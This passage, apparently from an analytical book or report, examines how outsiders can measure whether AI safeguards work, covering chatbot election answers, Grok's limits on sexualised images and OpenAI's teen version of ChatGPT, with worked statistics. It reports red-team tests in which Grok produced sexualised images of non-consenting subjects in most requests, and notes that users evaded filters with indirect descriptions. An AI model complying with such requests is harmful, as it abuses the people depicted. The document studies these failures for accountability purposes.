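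Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes software that sent each question to all five models at once through their APIs, three of them through another company's hosting service, rather than through the chatbot apps. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said this made the results "meaningless", because Llama 2 was a product for developers and the public used a different one, Meta AI. Google also objected that the testers had not used its consumer app. Anthropic had announced its pop-up only after the test, and said it would not appear in the API anyway.

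Angwin and colleagues acknowledged the limitation but defended the method, noting that other companies build apps and websites on these APIs, so voters may encounter the models without knowing it. They added that the guide Meta referred these developers to did not mention elections.

The objection is correct about the referral promises. OpenAI's promise covered ChatGPT and Anthropic's covered its chatbot, so a link missing from API output is not evidence against either company. API queries also cannot detect a pop-up, because it is part of the app's page and not the model's text. But the objection doesn't address the study's main finding, which was that the models gave wrong answers, including to any business that had built a voter service on them. The objection also could not show that the apps were better without tests of the apps themselves. When Proof News ran such tests, the results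 supported Meta and Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Angwin and colleagues wrote in their study that OpenAI had pledged not to misrepresent voting processes, and that some of GPT-4's answers did so. This charge doesn't hold up, because the pledge in OpenAI's announcement is a rule for people who build applications with its tools. It forbids them to create, for example, a chatbot that misleads people about who may vote. It is not a promise that OpenAI's own models will describe voting rules correctly.

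Proof News also found that the apps sometimes gave better answers than the APIs had. In January, GPT-4 said through the API that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. In March, the ChatGPT app correctly said that Texas bans clothing that promotes a candidate near polling places. But the app was running GPT-3.5, an older model, and the Claude app had moved from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Sonnet. Because the models and dates also differed, the improvement can't be attributed only to using the apps instead of the APIs.

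In mid-March Proof News ran the original questions through the APIs again and rated 52% of the answers inaccurate, one or two more than in January. This was close to a proper before-and-after test of accuracy, although Proof News did the fact-checking itself the second time, following the experts' earlier decisions where it could. As a test of the referrals, it had the same flaw as the first round, and the scoring made this worse. Some of the January experts had marked answers inaccurate for linking to unofficial sites, and they counted TurboVote as unofficial. An answer from Claude that referred users to TurboVote, as Anthropic had promised, could therefore have been scored as an error.

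### A million referrals

On November 8, 2024, three days after the election, OpenAI added figures to its January announcement. It said that "roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses" had directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the vote. On Election Day and the day after, around 2 million responses had encouraged people who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press.

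If the first figure is roughly right, OpenAI had the referral working by October. That is consistent with what Proof News found in March, but it does not establish when the referral began. The figure counts responses, not people, and like Facebook's figure for flagged ads, it lacks a denominator. ChatGPT would have supplied the link about nine times in ten if users asked 1.1 million voting questions that month, but only once in 20 if they asked 20 million.

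An outsider could have made some use of the number by combining it with a second measurement. Suppose a tester had asked the ChatGPT app 200 voting questions in October 2024 and received the link in half of the answers. OpenAI's figure of one million referrals would then imply about two million eligible questions, and the tester's result would show how reliably the app gave the link. The operators of CanIVote.org could also have counted the visitors who arrived from ChatGPT. Many people read a link without clicking, so a low count would not have refuted OpenAI, but tens of thousands of visits would at least have confirmed that the links existed.

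### The 2026 midterms

OpenAI changed its promise for the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT would "this fall" begin to display voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, instead of mainly sending people elsewhere. An update on October 20 announced that the feature was live in the US "across languages" and that responses also included links to official sources. Outsiders thus had an approximate start date in advance and learned two weeks before the election that the feature had launched.

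Several groups were testing chatbots' voting answers by then. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) used public products, namely the free version of ChatGPT and the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested six models (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). The group Innovating for the Public Good tested seven services, and its founder announced interim results a week before the vote (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

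| Test | When | Route | Answers with wrong or outdated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Public products | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Public products | None |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | API for five models, app for Meta AI | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Not given in the announcement | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics |

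All of these rates are far below the 51% of January 2024, probably in part because chatbots can now search the web. The rows do not form a trend, though, because the tests differed. States United asked three questions in six states in its first round and a longer list in three states in its second. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with disputed or recently changed rules, where a model is most likely to be out of date. They also found that another 16% of the English answers were correct but left out something a voter might need.

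States United came closest to checking OpenAI's 2024 referral promise, because it recorded where the answers sent people. In early 2026, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. This did not breach the promise, which had lapsed 14 months earlier. The promise had no start date, but OpenAI said on October 31, 2024, that ChatGPT would continue to direct people to CanIVote.org "through Election Day".

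Google's product changed around February 2, 2026, while States United was testing it. It began answering many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. The summaries had mentioned an official state site 55.6% of the time, but the lists, which contained no explanatory text, never did. A study that finished in January would have missed this change.

The earlier dispute about testing through APIs also applies to the 2026 results for Claude. De la Fuente and colleagues rated only 64% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Gardner reported that Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three. But States United's report includes a screenshot of the Claude app with a banner that directs the user to TurboVote, so the feature that Proof News could not find in March 2024 evidently exists now. The Institute's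 software could not have recorded the banner, because it sits outside the generated answer, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that APIs may lack the apps' election safeguards. A voter using the app might have received the same flawed answer with a link to a better source beside it. The screenshot does not show how often the banner appears.

A month after the election, Anthropic published *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which gives percentages where OpenAI had given a count. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic states in a heading that its safeguards "pointed people to reliable sources". The share of those election and voting conversations in which the banner appeared would test this claim.

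Nobody appears to have published a test of OpenAI's Democracy Works feature after it went live, although several groups audited chatbots' election information. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), published the day before the election, reports that a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) mentions several more audits, including one at MIT, and traces which sources five models used on the Senate races. These projects examined what the models answered, not whether a particular safeguard reached its intended users. Gardner's October sample might include some answers from after the launch, but the announcement does not separate them from earlier ones.

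States United's tests in early 2026 provided a usable baseline. ChatGPT linked directly to a state election site in 82.4% of its answers about polling places and 31.5% of its other answers. In the last two weeks before the vote, anyone could have asked the app the same questions to see whether the second figure had risen, and asked them in Spanish as well to test the words "across languages". A rise would not have proved that the new feature caused it, since OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model since the winter. But a figure still near 31.5% would have cast doubt on the claim that responses now included official links.

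## xAI's limits on sexualised images from Grok, 2026

Much of what Grok produces is public, so outsiders could count its images without prompting it themselves. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company owned by Elon Musk, who also owns the social network X. Users of X can tag Grok's account under a post and ask for an image, which Grok posts as a reply. In December 2025, a growing number of users asked it to undress people in photos that others had posted. By the time X announced limits in January, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, already had a large sample of the resulting images to use as a baseline.

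### Which Grok?

X first restricted image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers, on January 8 or 9 depending on the source. On January 14 it announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. It also said that it would block users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* works out which product each limit covered:

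| Where the user makes the request | Paying users only | Block on editing photos of real people | Block where the images are illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X, which replies in public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Grok tab in X's app and website | No | No | Apparently |
| Grok's own website and app | No | No | No |

The announcement left out Grok's own website, so it promised much less than that Grok would no longer undress people. When a Gizmodo reporter requested a revealing image of Musk on the website on January 15 and got one, that didn't contradict the announcement.

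X did not list the jurisdictions where it considered the images illegal. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without the subject's consent was already an offence, but creating one became an offence only on February 6, according to Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator. In January, X could therefore have argued that the third limit did not yet apply to a Londoner who made an image and kept it private.

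### Counting the public images

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives a baseline from 20,000 images that Grok's account posted between December 25 and January 1 at the request of about 8,500 users. AI Forensics collected the images without selecting for content. A Google model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, labelled each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Someone wore minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing someone in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13–14.

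Chance cannot explain a fall that large. A random sample differs somewhat from the whole it comes from, and for a share *p* in a sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 53% of 20,000 images, the margin of error is 0.7 percentage points. It should be a little wider because one user's images tend to resemble each other. Even a sample of 8,500 would give a margin of only 1.1 points, though. AI Forensics didn't give the size of its January sample. If it had looked at only 100 images and found 10 with minimal attire, the margin would have been about six points, still much smaller than the fall of more than 40 points.

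The second sample comes from the two days up to and including the announcement, so most or all of the fall had already happened when X announced the block. This fits a January 13 report in The Telegraph, mentioned in techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026), that Grok had begun to censor requests of this kind. X seems to have changed the product before announcing the change, so a baseline that ran up to January 14 would have included part of the improvement.

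The labelling is a bigger weakness than the sample size. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found that they confirmed the model's percentages, but a check that small can confirm a figure of 53% only to within about ten points. If the model made the same mistakes in both samples, those mistakes could hardly have caused the fall, but they could have affected the percentage that remained. For example, if it wrongly labelled one ordinary picture in 20 as showing minimal attire, it would report about 5% even if Grok had completely stopped producing such images, so part of the "below 10%" could be labelling error.

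The definition also matters, because "minimal attire" includes imaginary people and users who asked for pictures of themselves, whereas X's promise concerned photos of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took its own random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That figure can't be compared directly with AI Forensics' later one, because it used a different definition and covered a different period. The New York Times (2026) used another method on 525,000 images from the first week of January, in which one AI model found images of women and a second decided which were sexual.

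### A filter, or different users?

Between AI Forensics' two samples, X also restricted image requests to subscribers. Verified users requested 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterward. Paying users may always have requested fewer sexualised images, so the change in users could explain some of the difference between the samples.

The published figures don't rule this out. Suppose that before the restriction, 10% of the images for verified users and 65% of the images for everyone else had shown people in minimal attire. The overall share would have been

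0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% = 53%

Removing everyone else would then have brought the share down to 10% without any filter. For this to be the whole explanation, though, paying users would have had to be more than six times less likely to receive such images, which seems a large difference. AI Forensics had already worked out which images came from verified users, so it could probably have settled this by calculating the share of those images that showed minimal attire in December and comparing it with January's. Neither of its reports includes the December figure.

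Paying users may also have become more careful. Musk had warned on January 3 that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, and X presented the subscription rule as a way to hold abusers accountable. A count of public images depends on both what people request and what the system allows, so it would fall if users stopped asking. A better measure would be the share of requests for such images that Grok fulfilled. AI Forensics had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and used a second AI model to pick out the image requests, so it had much of the data needed to calculate this.

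We don't need to separate these causes to judge whether fewer people found such pictures under their posts. The number of images fell as well as their share, and the subscription rule alone cut the number significantly, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. But X had also claimed to have installed a technical block, and the refusals The Telegraph reported are more direct evidence of that than the percentages are. AI Forensics was suitably modest in concluding that its figures suggested "some safeguards".

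### The part nobody could sample

Users can also make images and videos on Grok's own website and app, and these are private unless the user shares them. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* drew on about 1,200 links to these files, as well as links indexed by Google or posted on a forum for deepfake pornography. The material was much more explicit than anything Grok's account posted on X.

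According to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, AI Forensics followed this up on January 19 by analysing 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Comparing this with the figure of under 10% does not establish that the site was far worse than the account, because AI Forensics did not explain how it had selected the conversations. If they came from shared links, as WIRED's did, they represent what people chose to share, and people who exchange links on a pornography forum are hardly typical users. Conversations chosen this way can prove that the site produced explicit material, but they cannot show how often it did so, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not solve that problem.

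Not all of this material broke a promise. X had announced nothing about the website, and xAI openly allowed some sexual images of imaginary adults. WIRED had reported the explicit material on the website a week before X announced the block, so the block did not cause it. Some users may have moved from X to the website in January, but showing that would require counts of the site's output before and after the block, which only xAI could produce.

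Desmarais also asked Grok for a sexual image on January 20. Grok refused, citing new xAI blocks on revealing images of real people. A chatbot's account of its own filters is weak evidence, because it may come from news stories. A single refusal is also weak evidence, because Gizmodo had got its image from Grok on the first attempt five days earlier.

### Nine reporters and their own photographs

Reuters made many more attempts. Six men and three women on its staff, in the US and UK, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to make them look sexually provocative or humiliated. They invented stories in which the person in the photo had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in the first round, on January 14–16, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those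 45 cases, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 of them, the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27–28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

To find out whether Grok would alter a photo without consent, the reporters needed a photo of a real person, but using a stranger's would have caused the harm they were investigating. They only pretended that consent was missing, and their colleagues knew about the test. They didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts, which laws against AI-generated abuse might cover, so the results don't show whether Grok would have refused more extreme requests.

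Reuters also put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Testing rival systems is an easy way to interpret a result when there is no agreed standard. If the rivals had produced the images too, xAI could have argued that the requests were borderline or that no current filter could catch them. Their refusals make both arguments hard to defend. The comparison shows what Grok could have done in January, but it cannot replace a baseline for judging whether Grok had improved since December.

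Reuters began its first round on the day of the announcement, so it had no baseline of its own either. The Independent's article also doesn't specify which Grok products the reporters used. It says Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of images, which suggests that at least some of the requests went through a private route. If they all did, X could have kept its promise about the account while Grok complied with four requests in five elsewhere. The fall that AI Forensics reported is therefore compatible with Reuters' high success rate.

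### Did the rate really fall?

Grok complied with 82% of requests in the first round and 67% in the second. Reuters could not determine whether the difference came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Standard statistical tests can at least estimate how likely a difference this large would be by chance alone.

Begin by supposing that nothing changed. The best estimate of Grok's constant rate of compliance is then the two rounds combined, 74 of 98, or 75.5%. Two rounds of this size would still differ somewhat by luck, and the typical size of that difference, the standard error, is

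√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) = 0.088, or 8.8 points

The observed fall was 14.4 points, which is 1.64 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference (*z* = 1.64). If nothing had changed, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten (*p* = 0.10). Researchers usually require a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance.

That does not mean that Grok stayed the same. The 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about three, so the data are compatible with a substantial repair and with none. The rounds were simply too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 67% at the usual threshold, a tester needs roughly

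*n* = 7.85 × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.144² ≈ 140

requests in each round. (The 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80%.) With 55 and 43, Reuters had little more than one chance in three of detecting a fall of this size, even if it was real.

Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats every request as independent. Nine people made the 55 requests, about six each. One person's requests are likely to share a photo, a writing style, an account and a country, and some were follow-ups in a conversation where Grok had already complied. If Grok complies with a reporter's first request, it will probably comply with the second, so the second adds less information than a request from someone new.

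Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of requests per person and *r* is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Nobody has published *r* for the Reuters test. If it were 0.2, the design effect for the first round would be about 2, and the 55 requests would be worth about 27 independent ones. Applying the same correction to both rounds would raise *p* to about 0.23.

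If each reporter had made the same requests with the same photos in both rounds, Reuters could have compared each request with its own earlier result, and differences between reporters would largely have cancelled out. Recruiting more reporters would also have helped more than having the original nine make more requests.

Even a very large sample could not have shown what caused any fall in the success rate. Reuters ran the second round five days after it first asked the companies for comment, so xAI might have fixed the cases it had heard about. Grok failed to produce the image in 24 cases over the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven. In the other 17, it sometimes gave no answer, a generic error message, or a picture of a different, apparently AI-generated person. An overloaded server would have lowered the success rate, as would a new filter.

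### If Grok had refused every time

If Reuters had run a third round of 55 requests and got no sexualised images, that would set an upper limit on how often the filter could be failing, though no such result could prove that the filter always worked.

If the filter fails with probability *f* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the rule of three:

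| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 55 | 5.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If users made 10,000 such requests a day, a rate of 5.5% would mean 550 images daily. The same caution applies to the three rivals. Even if Reuters put all 55 first-round requests to ChatGPT, its perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 18. The rule also assumes independent tests, so 55 clean results from nine people support a weaker conclusion than the table suggests, and it covers only requests like those in the test. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that by June users of Grok's website were getting round the filters with indirect descriptions. Researchers quoted there nevertheless thought the filters introduced since January had reduced the number of "undress"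 images, which is some evidence that the improvement lasted.

### "Legacy Media Lies"

xAI sent Reuters the same reply repeatedly and gave no other answer. Desmarais got the same words in an automated message. Neither X nor xAI told Reuters what, if anything, they had changed between the two rounds. A single dated entry from an engineering log would have been better evidence than another hundred requests to Grok. Facebook had at least disputed The Markup's denominator, which gave readers a specific claim to evaluate.

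Regulators can demand answers from a developer, but only within their legal powers. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation of X on January 12 and called the new measures "a welcome development" three days later, before it had tested them. On February 3, it explained that the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, if users can share them with each other on the service, or if the chatbot searches the internet to make them. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, which was almost the same gap as in X's announcement.

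Ofcom could investigate X, and on February 17 it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator updates when it begins new research, its staff would run the tests in February and March from accounts that Ofcom managed. This resembles what Reuters did, but Ofcom could also send X legally binding requests for information and compare the answers with its own observations.

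Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, gives no results for Grok. Ofcom had found that accounts that had not proved their age could still access some pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. Ofcom then dropped the child-safety part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional decision, and promised another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok on October 14. The January tests may therefore no longer describe the current product.

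The EU's investigation is also unfinished. On January 26, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. The outcome was still pending on December 3, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), which notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk. A ruling would not necessarily settle whether the January block worked, but X's internal records might. On January 8, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, and these may well show when engineers switched on each filter and how many requests it stopped.

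## OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, 2026

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology and entertainment for families, had a baseline for comparison because its Youth AI Safety Institute had spent the previous five weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. The institute could run the same prompts again after the launch and compare the answers. Reuters could not make this kind of comparison for Grok because it had no measurements from before X announced its limits.

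OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) made these main promises:

- Anyone who states an age from 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, gets the teen version automatically.
- When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can steer them to Study Mode, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying the answer. Parents and teenagers can also schedule Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.
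- Parents who have linked their account to their child's will receive alerts about eating disorders, in addition to the existing alerts about self-harm and violence.
- With teenagers, ChatGPT should avoid romantic language, and should not foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings.
- Teenagers will see reminders to take breaks, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and warnings before they upload sensitive images.

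The Youth AI Safety Institute's test report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, explains that teenagers use the same app and model as everyone else. When OpenAI knows or suspects that an account belongs to a teenager, it switches on extra instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features. OpenAI introduced these parts at different times and moved accounts to the new version gradually. The eating-disorder alerts went live only on September 10, more than three weeks after the announcement, so a test in August could not have assessed them.

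### The same prompts before and after

The first round of tests ran from July 13 to August 17 and the second from August 25 to September 28. The testers sent about half of their more than 4,000 prompts in each round. In the first round they used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, and others registered to 17-year-olds and not linked. After the launch, they repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts and added free accounts and other ages.

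The most important comparison used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard to fit the answers. The testers then recorded what each answer contained. The last column of the table shows roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, treating the two rounds as independent samples of 201.

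| Content of the answer | Before | After | Chance of such a gap if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 1 in 40 |
| Refers to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% | 1 in 25 |
| Points to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | 1 in 15 |
| Contains at least one of these three | 77% | 74% | 1 in 2 |
| Encourages talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 1 in 60 |
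| Uses urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | 1 in 130 |

A teenager in crisis was thus about as likely as before to get at least one resource, but less likely to get several, possibly because the answers had become about half as long. The Institute stresses in its summary that ChatGPT "missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals" after the launch. The figure is correct and is good evidence that the safeguard was weak. It is poor evidence that the safeguard had become weaker, because ChatGPT had missed 23% before the launch and the difference could easily be chance.

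The change in how often answers named a hotline differed by topic. On depression prompts, the share fell from 63% to 3%. The 390 prompts apparently covered 13 conditions with 30 prompts each, so those percentages would have to mean 19 and 1 answers out of 30. That is a drop of 18 answers for depression alone, while the total across all topics fell by about 20. On suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, which by the same reasoning is 23 and 20 answers out of 26, a difference that could well be chance. On substance use, the share rose from 4% to 58%.

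The ten-point fall was the net result of different changes across topics. ChatGPT almost stopped naming hotlines in answers about depression and started naming them in answers about drugs, while its answers about suicide changed less. The table's last column treats every answer as independent. That is doubtful, because whole topics moved together and the testers had left ChatGPT's memory on, so earlier conversations could influence later ones. Both rounds did use the same prompts, so the Institute could compare them answer by answer, which was not possible with the Reuters test of Grok.

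The Institute didn't measure how often different testers gave the same answer the same score. This matters little for hotlines, because an answer either names one or doesn't, but more for judging whether an answer refers someone to a "specific" professional.

### What else changed, and what didn't

ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual roleplay prompts in the rounds before and after the launch, which is reassuring about the product but isn't evidence of a new protection. Clinicians also judged much of the advice in the new crisis answers sound, and some of it better than in July. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT declined to name a minimum calorie intake and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

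Other answers had become less helpful. Before the launch, almost all answers to crisis prompts included a question, often to find out whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterward. Answers to the same mental-health prompts also became harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade one.

The promise about feelings made little visible difference. The testers used accounts of both ages to give ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, and most of the answers were functionally the same as before. When the user said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*,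 2026).

The homework results were worse. With Study Mode off, the new reminder appeared in 91% of runs, so OpenAI had clearly implemented it. But ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch. The testers ignored the reminder, so these results can't measure how many real teenagers it persuades. OpenAI had also promised only to redirect students, not to stop them.

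During Study Hours, a teenager could leave Study Mode by deleting the "@study" that ChatGPT put in front of the message. Common Sense Media counted this as a failure. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible. OpenAI's announcement said "on by default", so the company kept its promise as worded, though many parents would probably expect a schedule they set to be harder to bypass.

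### Which change caused the difference?

Even a difference too large to be chance may not be due to the teen version. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, in which case adults' answers might have changed in the same way. OpenAI also included the test accounts in at least one experiment. During a conversation about psychosis, it told the tester that they were giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT and asked which of two answers they preferred.

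A control group of adult accounts would have helped. If adult accounts had named a hotline in 40% of their answers in July and 30% in September, the equal fall would suggest that a change to the model was responsible. If their figure had stayed at 40%, the new teen features would be a more likely cause. The gradual rollout allowed another comparison, because for a while only some teenagers' accounts had the new version. Running the prompts on both kinds of account on the same day, as Imana and colleagues did with their paired ads, would have kept changes over time from affecting the results.

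According to Fried, OpenAI responded to the hotline finding by saying that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be right. If OpenAI was counting displays, its figure lacks a denominator, like its million election referrals. The mix of topics also matters, because a group of users who ask more about drugs than depression could have seen more hotlines after the launch. To settle the question, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline, broken down by topic.

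### Parental alerts on new accounts

To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four girls: one who wanted a plan to end her life, one who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

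The Institute's longer tests produced four alerts. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two arrived after the launch, each within an hour of the testers raising the topic. All four came from accounts with many earlier conversations about sensitive subjects, so the Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

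When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the findings, it told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public objection that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before activation was complete. If so, most of the test accounts that produced no alerts provide no evidence about whether the alerts work.

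The Institute checked its records and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. Its head, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that "several" accounts had passed the activation period without producing alerts. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written from inside the Institute, also reports failures "well beyond that window".

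This answer supports part of the finding. If a tester on a fully activated account asked for a suicide plan and no alert followed, the alerts can fail. But tests on "several" accounts can't show how often they fail. If OpenAI's system caught half of such conversations, tests on three eligible accounts would still produce no alerts one time in eight. The Institute could strengthen its case by publishing when it linked each account, when the conversation began and what the tester wrote.

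The Institute's theory about account history is less well supported than its finding that alerts can fail. The accounts that produced alerts had more sensitive conversations in their history, but they had also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's activation delay could explain much of the pattern. The Institute describes weeks of testing on the accounts that produced alerts after the launch, but it dates one of those alerts, about suicide or self-harm, to August 28, the fourth day of the second round. That account had only a few days of history unless the testers had also used it before the launch.

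A better experiment would vary one condition at a time. Testers could link two new accounts on the same day, use one only for homework and the other for increasingly worrying conversations, and after a week send the same explicit message from both. If only the second account produced an alert, its earlier conversations would be the likely explanation, and repeating the test several times would make the result convincing. The Institute suggests that a teenager with months of innocent homework chats might trigger no alert when first disclosing a crisis, but it did not test such an account.

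When no alert arrives, testers also can't tell which part of the system failed. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that software first flags a message and specially trained reviewers then decide whether there are signs of acute distress. The software might have missed the testers' messages, or a reviewer might have dismissed them, and only OpenAI's records could show which happened.

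OpenAI's objection also exposes a problem for parents. An August 1 copy of OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes linking and alerts at length, but warns only that changes to settings may not take effect right away. By October 28, the page said that it might take "up to a few hours" before OpenAI could send alerts. Neither the testers nor a parent who linked accounts when their child seemed to be in danger could have learned of this delay from the earlier version.

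### Age estimation after seven days

Some teenagers register as adults, so the Institute also tested whether ChatGPT would detect this. Testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

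OpenAI told Fried that its age-prediction system can take up to two weeks and is designed to use several signals rather than rely on one statement. It said users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals that include the account's age, the usual hours of activity, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A week-old account registered to a 19-year-old has little history, and its stated age wrongly indicates an adult.

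The test therefore shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after repeatedly giving their age as 13. That's a serious limitation, and OpenAI doesn't dispute it. But the Institute's broader warning that such teenagers "may never get the Teens experience" goes further than the test supports, because testing stopped halfway through the period OpenAI describes. Testing for another two weeks would have been fairer, as long as OpenAI had disclosed the period before the testers began.

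The announcement's wording added to the confusion. OpenAI wrote that people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" would enter the teen version automatically. It may have meant the age given at registration, but a parent could reasonably think that telling the chatbot a teen's age would be enough.

A panel of teenagers who had registered as adults could report whether ChatGPT had reclassified them, without sharing any conversations. Their accounts would have genuine histories. Long-running test accounts are better than a panel for testing alerts to parents, because researchers can't put real teenagers through a crisis and a false alert could frighten a real parent.

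### Proving that a safeguard was on

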